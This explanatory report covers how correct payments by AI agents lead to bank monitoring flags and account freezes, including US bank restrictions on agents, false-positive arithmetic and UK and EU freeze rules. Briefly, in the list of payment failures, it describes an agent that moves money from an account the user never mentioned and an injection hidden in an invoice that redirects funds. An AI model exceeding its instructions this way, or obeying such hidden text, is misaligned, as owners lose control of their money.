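# Downstream effects of correct AI agent payments: monitoring flags, account freezes and their spread

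## AI agents that pay, and the systems behind a payment

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through outside tools, such as a bank's payment interface. Some agents now pay bills, buy goods and move money between accounts. Even a payment that goes exactly as the owner wanted can cause trouble in systems the agent has no access to. For example, the bank's monitoring software may flag the payment for review, and the bank may then restrict the account, causing other payments from it to fail, including ones the agent had no part in. A downstream effect is a change that a payment causes in another party's system after the agent has finished its task. When one downstream effect causes others, this is called a cascade.

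Payments that people make by hand can have the same effects, but agents pay faster, without a person watching each payment, and often with limited information about the account they are paying from.

### What a payment agent does and how it reaches an account

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), give the example of a warehouse system that detects an incoming delivery, retrieves the matching bill and initiates the payment. The law firm Freshfields gives a consumer example in its briefing *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). A user asks for a holiday in Argentina below a set price, and the agent searches, watches prices, checks out and pays with whichever card earns the most rewards. In both cases a person sets the goal and the limits, and the software handles the details that a person used to decide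 at the checkout. Davidovic and Tourpe call this a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", and stress that adoption is still early and limited.

An agent can get access to a customer's money in several ways. The simplest is through a tool that the bank itself runs. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, is piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). An outside agent can instead use an approved connection, usually called open banking, which the bank provides separately for outside software. The connection has its own permissions, and the customer must agree to its use. Depending on the country and the bank, it may let the agent make payments or only read balances.

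A customer can also give the agent a username and password, which it uses to log in through the ordinary website. The National Law Review (2026) explains that banks dislike this because their systems cannot tell the agent from the customer, and the agent has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

Card networks have begun to replace the card number with a single-purpose token for the agent, and the cardholder can set spending limits on it. An agent can also pay from a wallet of digital currency, typically stablecoins, which are meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. A standard called x402 lets a website include a price in its reply to an agent's request, and the agent then pays from the wallet and continues. The wallet's code can cap payment amounts and restrict who can be paid.

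These routes differ most in how much the bank can tell about who is acting. A token issued for an agent identifies the agent, whereas a password login hides it. UK and EU rules also require payers to prove their identity with two independent elements, drawn from something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent cannot do this in the usual way. Freshfields suggests using a token, limited in time and scope, showing that the customer has already passed the check, but notes that none of the current rules explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a human.

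### The bank restrictions of late 2026

Large US banks reacted to the password route in October 2026. The National Law Review treats Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI assistant, a few weeks earlier as the apparent trigger. Within about a week, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup all said that they do not let outside agents log in as the customer and act. Bank of America took a similar position on moving money, as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The banks still mostly allow agents to read account data. Agents can retrieve balances through approved connectors such as Plaid, and Schwab is building its own connection that will let outside tools read account data but not start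 transactions.

Gulf News, relaying reports by Reuters and Axios of 22 October, found no confirmed customer losses, so the restrictions don't prove that agents were draining accounts. Axios had reported, however, that some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions. Schwab estimated that it blocked ten to twenty attempts a week. The banks also had a commercial motive. Checking accounts pay roughly 0.1 percent while alternatives pay 3.3 to 5 percent, so an agent that moves idle balances every night would deprive banks of cheap funding. The National Law Review cites one estimate of that loss, $47 billion a year. Either security or self-interest could explain the restrictions, and nothing published so far shows how much each mattered.

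Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead of banning agents outright. According to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests that arrive through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may block particular tools. The new section treats every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish business report, adds that a customer who withdraws an agent's authority must keep proof of having done so and remains responsible until the bank has received notice, a detail that drew much of the attention.

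The previous version of the terms, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already treated a human delegate's transactions as authorised by the account owner, even ones the owner "did not want or intend". The November terms apply much the same rule to software.

JPMorgan Chase's updated Digital Services Agreement also treats the instructions of an agent with access as the customer's own. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that this holds even when the agent makes a mistake or acts against what the customer asked. That article and Realtid date the change to 27 October 2026, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. The agreement forbids outside tools from logging in with a customer's credentials, but if a customer lets one in anyway, the bank can still hold the customer to whatever the tool does.

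Citi, PNC and Citizens followed with similar terms in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's terms do not cover the AI tools the bank itself provides. It is uncertain how far such clauses will be enforceable, because a bank's warning does not override federal consumer protection law, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes.

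If an agent's instruction counts as the customer's own, suspicion about the agent's payment falls on the customer's account, even when the payment went as intended. A clause that disclaims monitoring of agents does not exempt the account from monitoring, because banks have a legal duty to watch for money laundering and cannot contract out of it with their customers.

### One transfer, step by step

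Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment by an agent into three layers. In the first, intent and orchestration, the agent turns a person's goal into a structured request. The second, control and authorisation, checks that request against fixed rules. The third, settlement, moves the money. The language models behind most agents sample their output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different results. A payment system needs the same result every time, so the design confines this variability to the first layer. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle, but real arrangements do not always follow it, especially password logins.

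An ordinary transfer between two banks passes through more steps than three, and the information thins out at the very first one.

The agent sends the bank a payment instruction with the payee's name and account number, the amount and usually a reference. The agent may also have supporting information, such as the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and the owner's request. The bank typically doesn't receive any of this, so it has to judge the payment without knowing most of the reasons for it.

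**Authorisation.** The bank checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, that the account holds enough money and that the amount is within any limits. Banks in the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. Newer schemes for agents add a signed mandate, a digital document that states how much the agent may spend, on what and for whom. The agent learns whether the order passed, but the owner may not find out at this point unless the arrangement includes a confirmation on the owner's phone.

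**Screening.** The bank checks for fraud, money laundering and sanctions, and runs some of these checks on the payment before it leaves. It can refuse the payment or place a hold on it, which delays that single payment while someone checks it. For instant transfers in euro, EU law has replaced the check of each payment against the EU's sanctions lists with a check of every customer at least once a day, because the transfers must arrive within seconds and a person would have no time to investigate a false match. The bank doesn't disclose its scores and matches. At most, the agent gets a delay or a refusal, often with a very general reason code.

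**Clearing.** The payer's bank sends the details to the payee's bank, normally through a shared clearing system. The payee's bank runs its own checks. Its staff can see the payer's name, the amount and their own customer's history, but not the payer's history at the other bank. The operator of the clearing system handles messages between the banks and cannot see the dealings that led to the payment. The agent and its owner take no part in clearing, and even the payer's bank has limited control. Under Wells Fargo's terms of May 2026, the other institution completes a transfer between banks by "following its own rules".

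During **settlement**, the banks pay each other what they owe, usually in money held at a central bank, and the payee's bank credits the payee. An instant transfer in euro must reach the payee within ten seconds. The payer generally cannot revoke the payment after this point. The owner sees a lower balance, the supplier sees a higher one, and the agent may receive a confirmation.

**Later monitoring.** Both banks keep the record of the payment and continue to search it for signs of money laundering or other crime. This automated search, called transaction monitoring, can examine a payment together with others from the same hour or the same year. It flags payments or accounts for review. The bank's analysts can see these flags, but the agent cannot, and normally neither can the customer. The other bank has its own half of the data and may reach a different conclusion.

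The last step, monitoring after settlement, has no obvious place in the IMF framework. Davidovic and Tourpe treat settlement as the end of the payment chain, and they put anti-money-laundering filters in the second layer, which fits a check made before the money moves. They also remark that separating the layers shifts the risk from whether a single transaction is correct to how the whole system behaves. A flag on a finished payment is a small example of that.

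### What "payment accepted" means

An agent usually closes its task when the bank's interface returns a success status, but "accepted" can refer to different stages of a payment. ISO 20022, the message standard behind euro transfers, has separate status codes for an order that has passed technical checks, one whose settlement is in progress, and one whose settlement on the payer's account is complete. If the agent's software reduces all three to "accepted", the agent cannot tell whether the money has moved.

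Better software would fix that but would not close the larger gap, because even the most advanced of those codes describes only the transfer. It doesn't indicate whether a monitoring system will flag the payment in five minutes or an analyst will open the account's history on Monday. The confirmation is the same whether nobody ever looks at the payment again or the payment leads the bank to block the account. An agent that finds every payment in its log marked as successful therefore knows that its payments went through, but not what state the account will be in an hour later.

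### Correct payments and the other kinds

A correct payment is one that the account holder authorised, that went to the intended payee for the intended amount, and that the bank executed as instructed. All of these conditions have to hold. A payment can fail them in several ways:

- In an error, the agent misreads an invoice and pays €96,000 in place of €9,600, or pays the same invoice twice.
- In a hijack, an outsider takes control of the agent's decisions, for example by hiding text in an invoice that directs the money to another account. The usual name for this technique is prompt injection.
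- An agent can also exceed its instructions with nobody interfering. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* imagines a user who asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left. The agent finds money in another of the user's accounts and moves it across to complete the purchase, though the user never mentioned that account.

Each of these has a step that went wrong, which an engineer can try to fix. A correct payment has no such step, so tighter spending limits, confirmation by the owner or a better model might all leave it unchanged.

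The definition covers only how a payment came about and how the bank carried it out. A payment can meet this definition even if the supplier is dishonest or the bank has good reason to question it. For example, a business can correctly pay an invoice from a company that turns out to launder money, and the bank that flags the payment has then done its job.

A bank cannot tell from a payment order alone whether the payment is correct, because a hijacked agent and one working properly can send orders with identical fields through the same login. Bank terms like those of Chase or Wells Fargo also treat a payment as authorised by the customer even when the agent exceeded its permission. "Authorised" in such a contract determines whether the customer or the bank bears a loss. In the definition of a correct payment, it means that the account holder actually gave permission, either for that particular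 payment or through a standing mandate that covers it.

### An invented example

In the following invented case, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. In the table, a freeze is any restriction that stops money from leaving an account, whatever its legal basis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | The agent correctly pays five invoices of €9,600 each to a new supplier by instant transfer. The balance falls from €310,000 to €262,000. |
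| Friday, 16:05 | The bank flags the payments. |
| Friday, 16:20 | The bank freezes the account. |
| Friday, 16:30 | The owner stops the agent. |
| Friday, 18:00 | A sixth payment, waiting in the agent's queue since before the stop, has this as its scheduled time. |
| Monday, 09:00 | A payroll of €120,000 for 40 staff is due. The manufacturer lodged it at the bank earlier, and the agent has no knowledge of it. |

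## How a correct payment gets flagged

In the invented example, the bank flags the manufacturer's five payments at 16:05, when the supplier already has the money. The payments were correct, so the bank's software must have flagged them because they looked suspicious. Three kinds of check could produce such a flag: sanctions screening, fraud scoring and transaction monitoring. Banks and researchers often call a flag an alert or an alarm.

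### The three checks

| Check | Main inputs | Output | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | Names of payer and payee, compared with official sanctions lists | A possible match, for a person to confirm or dismiss | Usually before settlement; for instant euro transfers, largely a daily check of customers |
| Fraud scoring | Device, network address, login, payee and amount, compared with the customer's habits and known frauds | A score that leads the bank to approve, refuse or query the payment | Before settlement |
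| Transaction monitoring | Payments over hours, months or years, the customer's profile, the behaviour of similar customers | A flag on a payment, account or customer, for an analyst to review | Mostly after settlement |

Sanctions screening compares names, so a supplier that shares a name with a listed company will produce a match even if its invoice is ordinary. These false matches far outnumber true ones. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes EU lawmakers, who wrote that the "large majority" of payments flagged this way do not involve anyone on the lists. In the United States, *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 large banks, reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million. Some of the banks had found no true customer matches.

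False matches also led the European Union to change the screening procedure for instant euro transfers. Each bank must now check its own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once every calendar day, and again as soon as the lists change. Neither bank may repeat that check on the payer or the payee during an instant transfer, so each relies on the other to have screened its own customer.

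The ban covers only targeted financial sanctions adopted under one article of the EU treaties, according to HFW, another law firm. Banks may still screen individual instant transfers, including an agent's, for trade sanctions, US or UK sanctions and some EU counter-terrorism measures, and the regulation does not change their anti-money-laundering duties. Staff have no time to review the result of a check during an instant payment, so in practice the bank's software refuses the payment, or the bank lets it through and reviews it afterwards, as in the example.

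Fraud scoring estimates how likely it is that someone other than the customer is behind a payment, or that a fraudster has tricked the customer into making it. Victims of fraud complain, so the bank soon learns where its scores were wrong. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) notes that money laundering, by contrast, has no direct victim. Banks also generally hear little about what happened to the reports they filed. If the manufacturer's owner confirms that the five payments are genuine, that would largely resolve a fraud flag, but not a money-laundering flag, because a launderer would confirm them too.

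AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, expects banks to keep customer information up to date as well as monitor transactions. It put its draft guidelines out for consultation in June, and the final text is expected in the fourth quarter of the year (PayTechLaw, *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships*, 2026). In the manual that US bank examiners use, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists employee referrals and manual reviews alongside automated surveillance as sources of suspicion. Automated surveillance matters most for an agent's payments because no bank employee meets the agent.

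### Rules, models and the five invoices

The older method of monitoring uses fixed rules, which experts write in the form "if this, then flag". Jensen and Iosifidis call these rules easy to interpret but inefficient. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study with data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, reports that each bank sets its own thresholds and keeps them secret. An honest customer therefore cannot know when an invoice falls near one.

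*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives an example of such a rule. A US bank might flag every transaction above $10,000, near misses such as $9,999, and series such as five transactions of $2,000 within 24 hours. The last two conditions are meant to catch structuring, also called smurfing. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split a large sum into smaller ones. Suspected structuring accounted for 18 percent of alerts at the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that sorted their alerts by type.

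The manufacturer's five payments fit this pattern well. Each is €9,600, just under €10,000. They total €48,000, leave within minutes of each other, and all go to a company the account has never paid before. The US reporting duty applies to cash, not euro transfers, but a bank can choose a similar figure for its own rule. The payments might be for five identical deliveries, each with its own invoice, but the bank doesn't see the invoices. A bookkeeper who entered the same five payments by hand would have triggered the same rule.

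*Searching for Smurfs* tested whether launderers at Spar Nord knew the bank's secret thresholds. If they did, payments should have bunched just below the thresholds, and the bunching should have moved when the bank changed one. The study found no sign of bunching, and the distribution of transactions stayed the same after a change. A payment just below a secret threshold at that bank was therefore probably there by chance. The same can't be assumed for a public threshold such as $10,000, because anyone can deliberately stay below it.

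The newer approach is statistical. Jensen and Iosifidis describe it with a function

F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

where x stands for the recorded features of a payment, such as its amount and time, and y = 1 means that the bank ought to report it. The software flags the payment if F(x) is at least some threshold ε. With a lower ε the bank catches more crime and also flags more lawful payments. The same method works on a whole account or a whole customer, and this matters for an agent that makes many small payments. Each payment can score low on its own while the summary of the month's activity scores high.

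Some statistical methods need no examples of past crime. They sort customers into groups with similar behaviour, then pick out customers who don't fit or whole groups that seem risky. In one study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, researchers sorted about 2.4 million customers of a financial institution into seven groups and designated two as risky, one of which consisted of customers who made many low-value payments. A business that hands its purchasing to an agent could end up in such a group if the agent makes frequent small purchases. The researchers chose the risky groups by their own judgement, so the label doesn't show how many of those customers were criminals.

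Many banks combine rules and models. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that runs each payment through 70 to 100 rule-based scenarios. For some of the simpler scenarios, a random forest, which is a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, then scores each alert from 1 to 100 by how unusual it is. The bank tested using the scores either to close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, with a dedicated team evaluating the closures, or to send the highest-scoring ones to investigators first. In a system like this one, the model scores only payments that have already matched a rule, and a low score may keep a correct payment from reaching an investigator.

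### Why most flags fall on lawful payments

Even a fairly accurate monitoring system will flag mostly lawful payments if illicit ones are rare. In a made-up example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are illicit, and its software catches 80 percent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the lawful ones. The software then flags 80 illicit payments and about 5,000 lawful ones, so about 1.6 percent of its flags are correct.

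In general, if p is the share of payments that are illicit, d the share of those that the software catches and f the share of lawful payments that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p at one in ten thousand, f matters far more than d. Suppose agents make all of the payments, and f rises from 0.5 to 2 percent because their payments differ from the human payments the software was tuned on. The bank then gets about 20,080 flags, and only 0.4 percent of them are correct. The table adds two variations.

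| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of lawful payments flagged | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| The same, but every illicit payment caught | 100 | about 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 2% of lawful payments flagged | 80 | about 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Agents make a tenth of payments, with 2% of their lawful ones flagged and 0.5% of everyone else's | 80 | about 6,500 | 1.2% |

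Perfect detection barely improves the share of flags that are right. For half of the flags to be right, the software could flag only about one lawful payment in 12,500. In the last row, agents make 10 percent of the payments and receive about 31 percent of the false flags. Their owners would notice the higher rate of false flags well before the bank's overall figures looked alarming.

The system is useful even though few of its flags are correct. An analyst who picked payments at random would find one illicit payment in ten thousand, but among flagged payments the analyst finds about one in 64. For each illicit payment found, about 63 lawful customers also come under review, and the agent's owner is far more likely to be one of them than to be a launderer.

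### Where the 90 percent figures come from

Writers on money laundering often say that 90, 95 or 98 percent of alerts are "false positives". The industry usually means the share of flags that turn out to be wrong, which is 98.4 percent in the calculation above. This is easily confused with the false-positive rate in statistics, which is the share of lawful payments that get flagged, or 0.5 percent in the same calculation.

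Jensen and Iosifidis give the highest of these figures, writing that over 98 percent of alarms can be false. They cite McKinsey's *Network analytics and the fight against money laundering*, which says that banks' models "often exhibit" such rates but gives no data or source. The lower figure of "over 90 percent" appears in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, which takes it from Han and colleagues (2020). It also appears in a footnote to McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime*. A neighbouring footnote names a 2019 McKinsey benchmarking survey, but it isn't clear that the figure comes from that survey. Some of those who complain about false alarms also promote a remedy. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software vendor DataVisor, recommends machine learning that needs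 no labelled examples.

Actual counts are scarce. The best come from the Bank Policy Institute, whose 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which are confidential reports to the authorities. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, so about 96 percent of alerts seem not to have led to a report.

The true share of false alerts may be lower, because one report can draw on several alerts. If each report combined three alerts, 12 percent of alerts would have contributed to a report and 88 percent would have been false. The institute also lobbies for large banks, and it ran the survey to support its case that the current rules are outdated. Still, its figures are better documented than the 98 percent figure, because they are counts from named categories at a known number of banks.

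An alert can count as a true positive even if the payment was lawful. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) uses the usual definition, under which an alert is a true positive if an investigator judges it suspicious, whether or not anyone proves a crime. The bank must then file a report. Baer (2017) testified to the US Congress that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to trigger as many alerts and file as many reports as possible, since a report protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal. If he is right, some of the 640,000 reports concerned lawful payments too.

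At the surveyed banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about 26,000 reports drew a follow-up, equal to 0.16 percent of the alerts. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the follow-up rate is a poor measure of how many reports were useful. But it does suggest that a bank's decision to report is only a rough indicator of crime.

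Better models can reduce reviewers' workload. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51 percent and detected 80 percent of suspicious cases. If a bank with 100 alerts, four of them real cases, achieved both results at once, it would have 49 alerts left. About three would be real cases, and about 93 percent would still be false. The bank would also miss nearly one of the four real cases.

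The evidence makes it plausible that around nine in ten alerts at large US banks in 2017 ended without a report. What matters to an agent's owner is the chance that a lawful payment is flagged, which can't be calculated from this evidence because the survey's summary doesn't include the number of payments the banks handled. The 0.5 percent used here is therefore still an assumption.

### Many payments from one account

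An agent can also attract flags simply by paying more often. If each lawful payment has a chance f of being flagged, and the flags are independent of one another, the chance that an account with n payments gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The term (1 − f)ⁿ is the chance that every payment passes. At f = 0.5 percent, an account that makes 20 payments a month has a 10 percent chance of a flag that month, and one that makes 200 has a 63 percent chance. At f = 2 percent, those chances rise to 33 and 98 percent. An agent that splits one weekly order into many small purchases raises n, and therefore the chance of a flag, even though each purchase is legitimate and looks no more unusual than the single order would.

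Independence is a strong assumption, and real flags probably violate it. For example, the five supplier payments either all match the rule or none do. Suppose the 200 monthly payments came in 40 batches of five, and the bank flagged either a whole batch or none of it. With f still at 0.5 percent for each payment, the chance of at least one flag would drop from 63 to 18 percent. The expected number of flagged payments would stay at one a month, but flags would come five at a time and much less often.

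Accounts are also flagged at different rates, so an average of 0.5 percent can be wrong for a particular business. One that pays new suppliers every week may be flagged repeatedly, while another is never flagged. The formula also works poorly where the software examines monthly totals instead of single payments.

Flags can cluster strongly. In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) applied a set of rules to 816,227 trades on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and got 3,055,724 alerts, nearly four per trade. Buyer and seller could each set off alerts, and a single trade could match several rules. Only 4.5 percent of the activity was suspicious when counted by transaction, so dividing alerts by trades would give a badly misleading value for f.

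*TRACK* (2026) tested the formula's main implication, that more ordinary activity brings more false flags, on models that judge an account by its whole collection of transactions. It kept a trained model and its threshold fixed while feeding the model increasing amounts of ordinary activity from accounts with no laundering. In versions that pick out the most telling transactions, the false-positive rate stayed low and did not show the steady climb that a simple count of chances would predict. Versions that average over all transactions were more sensitive to the added activity, and their scores could shift substantially when a fuller history replaced a small sample.

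So a busy account won't necessarily attract more false flags, because that depends on how the software combines payments. This result comes from research models, though, and the formula fits better for rules that test payments one at a time. The experiment also added only ordinary activity, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent makes payments that the model already rates as unusual.

### Do agents' habits attract flags?

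People who expect correct agent payments to be flagged usually point out that agents pay fast, pay at odd hours, connect from changing network addresses, and pay companies the customer has never dealt with. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* makes this case most fully, though it offers no measurements. It warns that agents can break activity into thousands of small steps around the clock, "stressing thresholds tuned to human behavior". Its red flags include nonstop activity in bursts, many transfers just under a limit, access keys used from unfamiliar places, and accounts that become very busy immediately after opening.

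In *Agentic Commerce*, an article for the consulting firm Crowe, Faquir and Werle (2025) raise nearly the opposite concern, that monitoring would miss crimes because the usual red flags might not apply when an agent acts within limits that resemble ordinary consumer behaviour. They give no data either, and both firms sell compliance advice.

The evidence is stronger for some of these habits than for others. For speed, one documented type of rule counts payments within 24 hours. An agent that clears a week's invoices in a minute would match it, but so would an office that makes its payments every Friday afternoon. For new payees, the evidence is indirect. On OpenSea, frequent detection of new wallets, the closest equivalent to accounts in that market, was one reason for the high number of alerts. That setting is very different from a bank transfer to a new supplier, and the researchers wrote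 the rules themselves.

The evidence is weakest for odd hours and changing addresses. They are plausible inputs to a fraud score, since a thief with a stolen login may work at night from another country. An agent running in a provider's data centres could produce a similar pattern while making correct payments. How often banks flag agents for this reason is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of flag rates for agents and people. The 2 percent in the calculation above is therefore a guess.

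Any effect might also fade over time. According to the US examiners' manual, quoted in CLA's *Financial Institutions*, many surveillance systems can adapt to historical activity, trends or comparison with peers. After a few months, the software could treat payments at three in the morning as normal for this customer. An agent can even make an account more regular than a person would, by paying each bill on its due date with a complete reference. The riskiest period may be the first weeks after the customer hands over the payments, when the bank's profile of the account is still based on how a person used it.

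A bank could use data it already holds to test whether customers' payment behaviour becomes more unusual after they start using an agent. It would compare the same customers before and after, adjusting for the number of payments so that it didn't mistake higher volume for more unusual behaviour. But it would need to know which payments came from agents.

### Does the bank's monitoring know that an agent paid?

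The tokens that card networks issue for agents provide that information, at least for purchases, and technology companies have similar schemes. Faquir and Werle describe the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets OpenAI's ChatGPT buy things for a user while the payment company Stripe handles the purchase with a shared payment token. They also mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which works with PayPal's wallet.

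There is no good public evidence that the signal from such a token reaches the systems that look for money laundering. Faquir and Werle discuss the schemes and monitoring in the same article but do not mention any link between them. They think it possible, "if not probable", that traditional programmes were not designed for purchases between software and merchants. KPMG urges banks to treat an agent as an identity distinct from the customer and to record who built it and what it may do, which suggests that monitoring systems do not already receive this information.

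For the token to help a monitoring analyst, the merchant or network would have to pass the signal to the customer's bank, and the bank would have to store it with the payment record instead of only using it to approve the purchase. The monitoring rules or models would also have to take it into account. A bank transfer like the manufacturer's doesn't pass through a card network, so a card token would not help there. An agent that logs in with the customer's password gives the bank no signal to store.

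The signal also might not reduce false flags. A bank could use it to explain a burst of payments at night, or it could be more suspicious because an agent was involved. KPMG wants agent identity to be a primary component of risk, and notes that the existing rules contain no exception for agents. Even with a perfect signal, the bank would learn only who sent the five payments. To clear them, an analyst would still need to know why the manufacturer owed a new supplier the same amount five times.

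## From a flag to a frozen account

In the invented example, the bank freezes the manufacturer's account at 16:20, fifteen minutes after its software flagged the five payments. A person or a program at the bank decides whether money can still leave the account, since the flag alone does not restrict it. The law or contract the bank relies on largely determines how long the restriction lasts and whether the owner ever learns the reason.

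### What happens after the flag

Banks organise this work differently, but it usually begins with triage, the sorting of flags by urgency. An analyst investigates the flags that remain after triage by reviewing the account's history, looking up the payee and sometimes asking the customer for documents. If the payments still look wrong, the analyst passes the case to a senior officer, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The bank can restrict the account at any point, even before anyone has read the flag.

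Software produces the flag, often does part of the triage, and can impose a hold or freeze without a person's involvement. Banks have the most reason to allow this when they suspect fraud, because a thief could empty the account before an analyst finishes reviewing the case. Many fraud systems react to a rapid series of payment requests, often a sign that someone has taken over the account. Freshfields points out that an agent can legitimately produce the same pattern within seconds, though it gives no example of a bank freezing an account for this reason.

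The report needs a person's judgement, at least in the UK. In the National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action* (2026), the UK office that receives these reports advises banks that even a police enquiry should not be the sole basis for one. The bank must form its own suspicion and be able to explain it, so a monitoring program's score alone is presumably not enough either. But the legal bar for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that suspicion requires only a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. An analyst who finds five equal payments to an unknown company, and no invoices, could easily meet that test.

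The same issue of the magazine describes a case that went through every stage. A bank's monitoring system flagged an account for suspicious payment connections, and the bank began to suspect that the customer was working in the UK illegally. It asked for proof of the right to work, and the customer provided a passport with an expired permission. The bank decided to end the relationship and asked the authorities for consent to pay out the remaining balance of over £10,000. Instead, a law enforcement agency obtained a court order freezing the account, and an investigation ended with the forfeiture of more than £20,000 held in several accounts.

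In that case the bank questioned the customer before the court froze the money, whereas the manufacturer's bank froze first and has not yet asked anything. The agency also picked the case as a success story, so it shows how the procedure works but not how often the procedure catches the right person.

### Five kinds of restriction

Customers tend to call an account "frozen" whenever money will not leave it, but the cause can be any of the following.

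| Restriction | Legal basis | Who decides | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on one payment | Payment law or the account contract | The payer's bank | Usually hours or days; in the UK, at most until the fourth business day after the order for suspected fraud | The bank makes the payment or refuses it |
| Rejected payment | Payment law, the contract or sanctions law | Either bank, often through software | No continuing effect | The payer may send a new order |
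| Freeze | The contract, money-laundering law or a court order | The bank, a financial intelligence unit or a court | From minutes to many months | The bank or authority lifts it, a time limit expires, or a court takes the money |
| Sanctions block | Sanctions law | A government lists the target, and the bank identifies the match | No fixed limit | The government removes the name or grants a licence, or the bank finds that the match was false |
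| Account closure | The contract, within limits set by law | The bank | Permanent | The bank pays out the balance, sometimes only after official consent |

A financial intelligence unit is the national office that receives suspicious activity reports. In the UK it is part of the National Crime Agency.

One restriction can also turn into another. A bank may freeze an account under its contract with the customer on Friday, report them on Monday and decide a month later to close the account. The customer sees one long interruption, although its legal basis has changed twice.

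### The United Kingdom

UK banks work under separate rules for fraud against the customer and for money that may come from crime.

UK banks can delay a payment if they suspect fraud. A bank must normally get the money to the payee's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to take up to 72 hours longer for certain payments, according to the official memorandum reproduced by Better Regulation. To do so, it must establish by the end of that business day that it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank may use the extra time only for enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party. An order received on a Friday can be delayed until the following Thursday. The bank must tell the payer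 about the delay, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024).

This power protects customers whom someone else has deceived. It does not help a bank that suspects its own customer of laundering money.

The main law on suspected criminal money is the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. i-law's *Extending the SAR moratorium period* explains that a bank that moves money it suspects to be criminal property risks committing a laundering offence itself, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The bank can protect itself by reporting what it proposes to do and asking for consent, which is officially called a request for a defence against money laundering. The bank stops paying out the suspect money because of the risk of prosecution, although the law doesn't directly order it to freeze the account at this stage.

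The request starts a clock:

- The authorities have seven working days to answer, counted from the first working day after the request. If they do not refuse in that time, the law treats the bank as having consent.
- A refusal starts a moratorium of 31 days, in which the bank still has no consent. If the moratorium runs out, the law again treats the bank as having it.
- A court can extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time, and by at most 186 days in total, under a later section of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. The court must be satisfied that investigators are working diligently and quickly, that they need more time, and that an extension is reasonable.

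The maximum is therefore 217 days from the refusal, though the period can extend automatically while a court is considering an application. Investigators can meanwhile ask a court for an account freezing order, which normally lasts up to two years. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* attributes the growing use of these orders to their speed, low cost and lower standard of evidence.

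Banks don't need consent for amounts below a threshold, which rose from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and, according to The Paypers, to £3,000 in July 2025. An agent's grocery order would usually fall below it, but a payroll for 40 people would not.

### The European Union

Under the 2015 EU directive that still governs this area, a bank must not carry out a transaction that it knows or suspects involves the proceeds of crime until it has reported its suspicion and followed any instructions from the financial intelligence unit. If holding the payment back is impossible or would warn the suspects, the bank may make the payment first and report it immediately afterwards. National law sets most of the time limits, so the same suspicion can delay a payment longer in one member state than in another.

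From 10 July 2027, a regulation adopted in 2024 will set a common period of three working days after the bank's report. If the bank hears nothing to the contrary in that time, it may carry out the transaction after assessing the risk, though a cautious bank could still refuse.

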